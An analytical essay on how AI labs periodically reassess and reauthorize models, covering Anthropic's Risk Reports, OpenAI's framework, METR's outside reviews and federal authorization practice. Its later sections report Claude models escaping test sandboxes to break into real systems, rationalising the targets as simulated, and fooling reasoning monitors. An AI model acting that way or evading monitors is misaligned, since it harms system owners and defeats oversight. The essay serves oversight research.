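Each report describes Anthropic's models and safeguards as of a *coverage date*, which may be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that staff would not have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a coverage date of July 15. If the next report takes the full six months, readers will by then be relying on information up to seven months old.

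A report must cover every model that the public can use on the coverage date. It must also cover any model used only by Anthropic's staff that the company believes could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. The risks that count are sabotage by an AI system with wide access to sensitive systems, and AI speeding up research so much that new dangers arrive very quickly. Reports automatically include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

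For each threat, the report sets out what the models can do, how they behave, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The part closest to a reauthorization decision is the *risk-benefit determination*, in which Anthropic must then explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why.

In each report, Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the previous report, including temporary ones. It must reconsider its decisions since then to use risky models internally, and admit which of its published safety goals it missed. If the company had switched off part of its internal monitoring in September 2026, it would have had to record the change, but could generally have waited until the next report, as late as February 2027, to disclose it. For lasting changes, Anthropic must make a "strong attempt" to avoid a significant increase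 in risk. A drug maker, by contrast, needs its quality unit's approval before it changes its manufacturing process.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

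The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a company's models add little danger because other developers' models are dangerous anyway. The extra approval makes sense because every lab can make this argument at once by pointing to the others. But the policy leaves judgment calls about how to interpret it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose approval is otherwise enough. That officer would therefore probably decide whether a report relies on the argument heavily enough to need approval from the board and the Trust.

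About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Outside experts must review a report's substance only if the report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and its public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request such a review at any time.

### Analyses between reports

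Two events require Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model without waiting for the next Risk Report. The first is the public release of a model that the company considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than those earlier models. After such a finding, Anthropic has 30 days to publish.

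The 30 days run from the finding, not from the start of use. If Anthropic began using a model on September 1 and made its finding on October 15, the analysis would be due on November 14, when the model had been in use for more than ten weeks.

Both conditions concern new or newly understood abilities. Worse behavior, access to more tools or an incident does not trigger an analysis unless Anthropic also concludes that one of the two conditions applies. The server faults of 2025 and the Claude Code bug of March 2026 would not have qualified. A lab would need much broader revalidation triggers for everyday agents.

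Even a major finding about catastrophic risk can fall between the two conditions. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

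Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. But the rule on analyses between reports applies to a particular model already in use, so it is unclear whether a conclusion about a trend starts the 30-day period. The requirement for outside review also depends on a model crossing the threshold. In the filing, Anthropic promised further reports, but the policy does not clearly set a date for them. A lab that writes its own triggers could avoid this gap by requiring a review within a fixed time after any finding that a limit has been crossed, whether the finding concerns one model or many.

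### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and defines High and Critical levels of capability in each area. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties in California and the EU, but said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

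Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. Its first version, in May 2024, had a schedule much like Anthropic's original one, with new tests after sixfold growth in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025 the company replaced these figures with a promise to test its most powerful models "regularly". Both labs that began with a three-month interval gave it up, Anthropic after 13 months and Google DeepMind after nine.

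| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What restarts an assessment | The schedule, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | A new frontier model, or a change to an existing one that makes the earlier assessment inapplicable | An exceptional jump in capability, or new findings after release |
| Fixed interval | Three to six months | None | None |
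| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | A corporate governance body |
| If safeguards fall short | No automatic consequence, but Anthropic must explain why it is continuing | No release at the High level; at Critical, development also needs adequate safeguards | No general release of a model that has reached a critical level |

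OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release, so its release schedule largely determines how often it reviews its models. When releases come every few weeks, it may test more often than Anthropic's schedule requires. But this approach can miss new risks from an older model that stays in use while its surroundings change. Suppose customers keep using a model for a year, and in that time outside programmers build tools that make it much better at breaking into computers. A fixed interval would prompt a new assessment, but OpenAI's release schedule would not, because OpenAI hasn't changed the model.

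OpenAI's rules are stricter than Anthropic's about what happens after a bad result. In the 2025 text, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified which safeguards would be sufficient. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

That gap became pressing in 2026. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was revising the framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. (Hugging Face hosts AI models.) New monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards. It released GPT-6 Astra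 within days.

The safeguards may have been adequate. But it is risky for a company to decide what counts as adequate after a model is ready for release, because each extra requirement would then visibly delay it. Device makers have to set their pass marks before they see any results for the same reason.

OpenAI also left itself an exception to its limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a Critical-level model if a rival had already released a similar one. It is uncertain who now does the assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. A policy that names the decision-makers offers less protection if the people who gather their evidence have moved to other work.

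### How close this comes to process verification

A Risk Report is much like a drug maker's annual product review. Both follow a schedule, cover everything on the market, examine past departures from normal practice and end in a decision by named people. They differ first in what they are meant to find.

Anthropic's policy deals with the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's survival. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the refund agent wrongly paid $80 in every one of its 2,000 daily conversations, it would take about 1,700 years to lose even $100 billion. An agent can therefore fail its customers every day without giving either company reason to act under its policy.

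The reports also contain little information about particular configurations. At the pace of April 2026, Claude Code would go through about 270 versions in six months. A report on the underlying models can establish that none of them is likely to help build a weapon, but not that version 200 handles permissions as well as version 1.

Anthropic mostly relies on argument where a drug maker would compare measurements with limits. Earlier versions of its policy listed specific controls for each level of danger, which the company came to see as too rigid. It now asks developers for a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, and concedes that they may disagree about what makes an argument strong. Relying on argument is hard to avoid for rare disasters, because no lab can count enough of them to estimate a rate. But a lab can count wrong refunds, so this reason doesn't justify doing without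 limits for them.

Even the numerical threshold has changed. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision clarified that steady or slowing overall AI progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue.

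The reasoning is coherent, but the timing was awkward because the revision took effect on July 8, a week before the August report's coverage date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by that date. A factory that redefined a specification a week before a review would have to show that it hadn't made the change in order to pass. Anthropic published the new wording alongside the old, which at least lets outsiders judge the change.

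No lab's approval expires, either. If Anthropic published a report late, its models would stay in service, and the yearly procedural check would probably record the lapse. Shutting down every Claude model over a three-day delay, like the one in 2024, would be absurd. But the company could accept a smaller penalty, such as releasing no new models until the overdue report is out. That would give it a strong reason to finish on time without disrupting current users.

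### The dispute over the 2026 rewrite

In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 removed that general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

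Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful lab paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still includes two conditional promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic is about to build a model over the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The other applies if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Applying either promise requires knowing what other companies are doing in private, and Anthropic admits that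 it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions are met.

Critics object that the old promise was valuable because it was unconditional. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a public statement against Anthropic's risk-taking and cited the dropped commitment. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The number shows how widely people share the concern, but not whether a pause by one company would make the world safer.

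Whether the old promise was worth keeping depends mainly on what the other labs would do. It was worth keeping if they would slow down too, or if governments would step in. If the other labs would carry on at full speed, Anthropic's argument has force. Critics can reply that a company that drops a promise before the difficult case arises also makes other labs less likely ever to trust one another enough to slow down together.

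Version 3.1 of the policy made explicit that Anthropic can still pause when it chooses, and on November 30, 2026 it did. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down and wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on speed. Such a law would partly answer the objection that the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

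The argument about competitors is much weaker for a deployed agent than for the next frontier model. A lab that suspends its refund agent for a week, or returns it to last month's version, loses some business but hardly any of its ability to do research. The lab could therefore promise to restrict any agent that breaches its approved limits, whatever other labs do. The November pause applies only to new releases. Anthropic's next scheduled decision on models already in service is the Risk Report due by February 2027.

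## The August 2026 Risk Report and its outside reviews

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, with a coverage date of July 15. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has since reviewed two of the report's main sections, so outsiders can compare Anthropic's periodic assessment of its own models with criticism from reviewers who saw nonpublic evidence.

### Coverage and rating

*Misalignment* is a model's tendency to pursue goals, or use means, that its developer did not intend. In its section on this risk, Anthropic focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model it calls Model 2, and covers its other models separately. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appeared more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. An internal model still belongs in the review because staff may give it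 access to the company's code and servers.

Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The rating for automated research stayed at low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic was less sure of it. The models now do so well on the company's best tests of research ability that those tests can no longer measure progress.

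Anthropic began the search that uncovered the incidents on July 23, eight days after the July 15 coverage date, although the earliest incident it initially found dated from April. If it had ignored everything it learned after the coverage date, it could have published a rating it already had reason to doubt. A coverage date should therefore determine which models and safeguards a review describes, but the reviewer should use all the evidence available on the day of signing.

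The worse rating had few visible consequences. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. For the refund agent, the lab could decide in advance what happens after a worse rating, such as halving the refund cap until the next review.

### An argument in eight claims

Anthropic's case for the low rating separates the misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed. The second kind could be *pervasive*, affecting a model's behavior nearly everywhere, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in certain situations. In paraphrase, Anthropic makes eight claims:

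1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. Known misalignment should do little harm.
3. Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has found is very unlikely.
4. Severe context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found should do little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
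6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Claim 6 offers only modest protection, so the case depends heavily on claim 3. Anthropic supports claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, an examination of how it trained the covered models, and its alignment tests. From the experiments, and separately from the examination of training, it concludes only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely."

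The value of the alignment tests depends on what share of misaligned models they can detect. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of severe hidden misalignment before testing, and a model without it always passes. If the tests would detect 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to 0.5%. If they would detect only 10%, a pass lowers it only to 4.5%.

Anthropic lists reasons why its tests may detect less than it thinks. Models may recognize tests more often, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, than Anthropic expects. Capabilities may also change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. That review may well find gaps in the reasoning, but it is poor evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

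### Departures from intended practice

Anthropic also disclosed several times when its safeguards had not worked as intended. The largest case with available figures involved filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the people with access, but Anthropic concluded that many vendors could not have screened out those the filters were meant to stop.

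A software flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so staff could find out what the filters would have caught only by going back to the raw conversations.

A drug maker's deviation record states what went wrong, when it started and ended, which batches it affected, why it happened and what the company did about it. Anthropic's disclosure includes much of the same information. Anthropic also reopened an earlier decision, as a drug maker does when a newly discovered fault affects batches already on sale. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic retroactively worsened its February rating for the less advanced chemical and biological weapons because it had assigned the rating without knowing about the gap.

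A deviation log is more prompt than the Risk Report and easier to check for omissions. Factory staff open a record when they notice a problem, and the quality unit considers it before releasing the batch. Readers of the Risk Report learned of the missing filters about four months after Anthropic restored them. They also cannot tell what Anthropic left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was at first skeptical of these reports but came away somewhat reassured, assuming the company had not silently omitted the worst. A factory inspector does not have to assume this if staff number the records in sequence, because the inspector can ask for number 47 when the file jumps from 46 to 48.

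A simple daily check could have exposed the filter fault within a day instead of eleven months. Software would send each platform a harmless message written to trigger the filter and raise an alarm if nothing blocked it. The lab could test the refund agent's cap the same way, by attempting a $101 refund on a dummy account through every channel customers use.

### METR's two reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the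 public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both lines of reasoning support the same rating, but how long it should last depends on which one is used. A rating based on strong safeguards can still hold for a more capable model if the safeguards work on it, while a rating based on the models' inability to cause a catastrophe no longer holds once a more capable model is in use. Suppose a reviewer renews the refund agent partly because it has never managed to get around the payment system's checks. That reason no longer applies when the agent gets a better model, even if every error rate stays the same, so the record should state which reasons depend on the agent's limits.

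Jurkovic and colleagues based their lightweight October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed all of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes that didn't alter the conclusions. The right to veto still limits what readers can infer from a favorable review, because they would never learn of an unfavorable one that a company had blocked.

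METR published its review of the automated-research section on November 5. It had much more access, as Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, although it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold of doubled AI progress.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"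 would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's wording is better. Suppose, for illustration, that an estimate of 1.97 has a modest standard error of 0.2. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, there is a 44% chance that the true factor is above 2. As with the refund agent's Cpk, a reviewer should record that the evidence does not show which side of the limit the true value is on. Anthropic's later announcement that it had met the threshold does not establish whether the July models did, because it was based on future models and the overall trend.

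Anthropic had no veto over the conclusions METR reached with this wider access, but it could redact non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

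Anthropic's reason is serious because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could speed up the race Anthropic says it wants to slow. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where another expert might have disagreed.

A reviewer's conclusion can depend on evidence outside the report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of the February report. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

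METR accepted Anthropic's rating in all three reviews but found the case for it inadequate in two. A lab that recorded only whether its outside reviewer agreed would lose the second finding, which is the more useful one. A reauthorization record needs separate entries for whether the reviewer thinks the agent is acceptable and whether the lab's own evidence shows that it is. If the reviewer accepts the agent but finds the evidence inadequate, the lab might renew for a shorter period and list the evidence it has to produce before that period ends.

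### The search for missed break-ins

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then looked for similar cases among its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, found three incidents, and disclosed them on July 30.

The incidents happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use, and nobody can estimate how often it would occur there from these tests.

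Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, reports that the first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. These runs had also had internet access, and one contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since it occurred in January.

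Anthropic chose what to include in its first search based on which tests it believed could reach the internet. A misconfiguration means that such a belief is wrong, so this method was likely to miss the fault it was meant to find. The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents. Software first looked for signs of an actual connection, such as public internet addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

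The second search is far more convincing than the first, but it does not rule out other incidents. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four known cases. Finding all four therefore supports a catch rate of at least about half, if the known cases are typical. They may be easier to find than others, since earlier searches had already found them.

Having people check a random sample would add little. If they read 3,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts and found no missed incidents, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed incidents would be 1 in 1,000, or up to 9,200 in total. The three original incidents comprised six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of them.

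A better test of the search would be to plant realistic break-ins among the transcripts, including some with misleading reasoning. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A Claude reviewer could make the same mistake with an incident nobody knows about yet.

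A look-back on the refund agent should likewise start from records that do not depend on the suspected fault. Suppose the lab learns that the agent sometimes refunds a canceled order twice. The lab should start from the payment processor's list, which contains every transfer, because a search of conversations the agent labeled as refunds would miss any payment it labeled as something else. Some faults also destroy records, as Anthropic's filter flag did, so the lab has to check for missing records too.

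Anthropic later changed its account of the cause. On July 30, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers reran the models from points within the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and concedes that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

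In a deviation investigation, the cause determines the remedy. Closing the open connection would be enough if that were the only fault, but if the model also explains away signs that it is doing real damage, it may do so again wherever another barrier fails. Anthropic worked on both problems. It hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside partners, and reports adding tests modeled on the incidents. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A drug maker that found its remedy had removed only some of the fault would keep the investigation open. The result for the newer models is also hard to interpret, because they acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

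Anthropic's routine checks had not found any of this. Its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and the company started looking two days after another company's disclosure. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic to object that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since reported that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behavior.

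### Who should check the decision

A drug maker's quality unit is part of the company, so it knows the process well and can act quickly. An FDA inspector works for the government and can examine a factory even if the company objects, which helps if the quality unit gives in to pressure from its employer. AI labs have tried several kinds of outside check in 2026, and none closely matches either role.

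METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what non-public information to disclose, and then wrote a public report on the industry. It assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than timed to model releases.

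METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its report. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without any public announcement. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth left because of what METR found. A factory cannot hide an unwelcome FDA inspection this way. METR acknowledged that it offered the option partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies, and it did not present the pilot as robust accountability. An evaluator could easily fix this problem by publishing the list of participants at the start and reporting any withdrawal.

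In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. The company compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also set out criteria for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

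The comparison with bank examiners is too generous. In September, when Anthropic had only promised the arrangement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally treat such ties, such as having lived with someone at the audited firm, as a conflict of interest.

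The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement. The record so far weakens the objection about closeness. METR called one of Anthropic's cases far from adequate while Anthropic still had a veto, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed a threshold that the public report said it had not reached. Having to hand over complete files can also expose a gap before the outside reviewer reads them. The staff who found the fourth incident were also gathering records for METR at the time.

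In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Having four assessors makes it less likely that all of them overlook the same thing. But an agreed scope has the same weakness as Anthropic's first search, because a fault may lie outside the area the company thought worth examining.

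| Checker | Position | Access | Publication | Power over the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug maker's quality unit | Inside the company, outside production | Production records | Internal | Approves or rejects each batch |
| FDA inspector | Government | Factory and records, by law | The agency publishes warning letters | The agency can seek seizure or an injunction |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Outside nonprofit | Models and information that companies supplied | No company approval, but redactions and silent exit | None |
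| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Outside nonprofit, embedded | Like an employee's | No veto; narrow redactions | None announced |
| OpenAI's assessors, from November 2026 | Four outside organizations, embedded | Within an agreed scope | Independent; redactions and requests for delay | None announced |

Redactions do more damage in the last three rows than they would for an FDA inspector, because the FDA can act on a trade secret while keeping it confidential. An evaluator who cannot stop a product can influence the company only through what others learn, so redacting the evidence removes much of that influence.

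In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, doubts that outside evaluators can yet do an inspector's job. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should act more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other companies can copy what works, outside researchers can form their own views, and everyone can see which evaluators are good.

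That argument fits catastrophic risk much better than it fits the refund agent. The lab has defined what counts as a failure for the refund agent, the limit and the method of counting, so an outside inspector can already verify whether unauthorized refunds stayed below 1 in 1,000. The lab could give the renewal decision to someone outside the refund team who can refuse renewal and whose pay does not depend on the agent's sales. Once or twice a year, an outside auditor would choose which conversations and payments to examine, regrade them without seeing the lab's grades, and report to both the retailer and the lab. The lab would have no veto under the contract, and the auditor would have to tell the retailer if the lab ended the audit early.

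## Authorizations that expire or shrink with the evidence

US federal agencies may not start running an information system, such as a benefits database, until a senior official has formally accepted the risk. Agencies call this approval an *authorization to operate*. They used to have to renew it every three years, but since 2013 they have been able to replace the fixed term with frequent decisions based on current monitoring data. A lab would need something close to this for an agent.

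### From a three-year term to ongoing authorization

Before a system goes live, assessors check all its security controls, such as login rules and backups. An *authorizing official* then reviews their findings and the plan for fixing known weaknesses, and decides whether the agency's need for the system justifies the remaining risk. Most agencies set an end date for this decision. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to reauthorize each system every three years or after a significant change.

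Late in a term, the official could be relying on evidence almost three years old. In November 2013, OMB dropped the separate three-year review for agencies that make ongoing decisions based on monitoring data.

Dempsey, Ross and Stine (2014) explained in *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* how NIST expected this to work. The official reviews current information on a set schedule and decides each time whether to confirm that the system may keep running. In NIST's example, officials review high-impact systems weekly, moderate-impact systems every two weeks and low-impact systems monthly. Some events require an immediate review, including a new threat, a rise in the number of weaknesses found and a new use for the system. A change of authorizing official also requires one, presumably because the new official has not yet accepted the risk. A lab could apply the same rule when the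 person who signs an agent's renewals changes.

A system qualifies for ongoing authorization only if it has passed a complete initial review and the agency monitors all of its security controls. People must check any control that automated tools can't. For moderate-impact and high-impact systems, someone independent of those who build and run the system must produce or analyze the monitoring information. An agency may drop an authorization's end date only if its monitoring is good enough to support ongoing authorization decisions.

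A monitoring failure alone can require a full reauthorization if it raises the risk above what the agency tolerates. By that standard, the refund agent could need reauthorization because its refund log broke, even if nobody had seen a wrong payment.

The refund agent would only partly meet NIST's conditions. Software can test the payment cap every day, but a week of audits provides fewer than half of the 3,000 clean audits needed to support the limit on unauthorized refunds. If an agent changes every week, the lab might never have good enough evidence to drop the end date.

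Frequent reviews can also become a formality. An official reviewing 50 high-impact systems every week would make 2,600 decisions a year, which at an hour each is more than a full-time job. Software can save time by showing only what has changed, but the official then depends on whoever decided which changes to show.

NIST has since incorporated this guidance into its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The related security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires organizations to update their authorizations but lets each one choose how often.

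### Defense software without a drift trigger

The US Department of Defense's main process for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, includes a continuous authority to operate. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the department's guidance gives program offices enough direction to buy AI. They took two invented programs through the planning stage. One combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other is conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

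Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting program, they rated the guidance on testing as explicit and the guidance on data, cybersecurity, human oversight and management after release as partial. A federal memorandum on buying AI already covers monitoring after release, returning to an earlier version, and performance standards for new versions. But none of the documents sets clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining the model or authorizing it again. Lugo and Davis warn that a program office might therefore treat a major model change as an ordinary software update. They found the same guidance generally sufficient for the flight planner.

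These ratings describe documents rather than real programs, and one person assigned them all. A capable program office may already write its own triggers, but one that doesn't know to ask for them is likely to rely on the contractor's approach, and the contractor has a reason to tolerate more drift than the buyer would. A retailer that buys a refund agent from a lab is in the same position. Lugo and Davis recommend that each AI program's support plan define its triggers for retraining, rollback and reauthorization.

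### Certificates for a level of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that outside bodies issue *autonomy certificates*, which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They define five levels by the role that remains for the user. Their "user" is whoever makes the request, which for refunds would be the customer. Since customers can't approve their own refunds, this table puts the retailer's employee in that role:

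| Level | Human role | What the refund agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Look up orders and policies when the employee asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the work with the employee, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Handle the case and ask the employee's advice on doubtful claims |
| 4 | Approver | Handle the case and ask only for specified approvals, such as refunds above $50 |
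| 5 | Observer | Act alone, while the employee can read the log or switch it off |

An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice and does not have to rise with its ability. A developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every payment.

To get a certificate, the developer gives the issuer access to a working agent and an *autonomy case*, a structured argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. The issuer, which could be a government institute, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, runs its own private tests, then either grants the certificate or asks for changes. The certificate covers one combination of model, instructions and tools in one environment. If any of these changes, the developer has to apply again, though minor updates can get a faster review.

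At 45 releases a month, almost every application would need the faster review, and the proposal leaves open who decides that an update is minor. It also ties renewal to changes rather than dates, so a slow change in the retailer's customers might never prompt anyone to apply.

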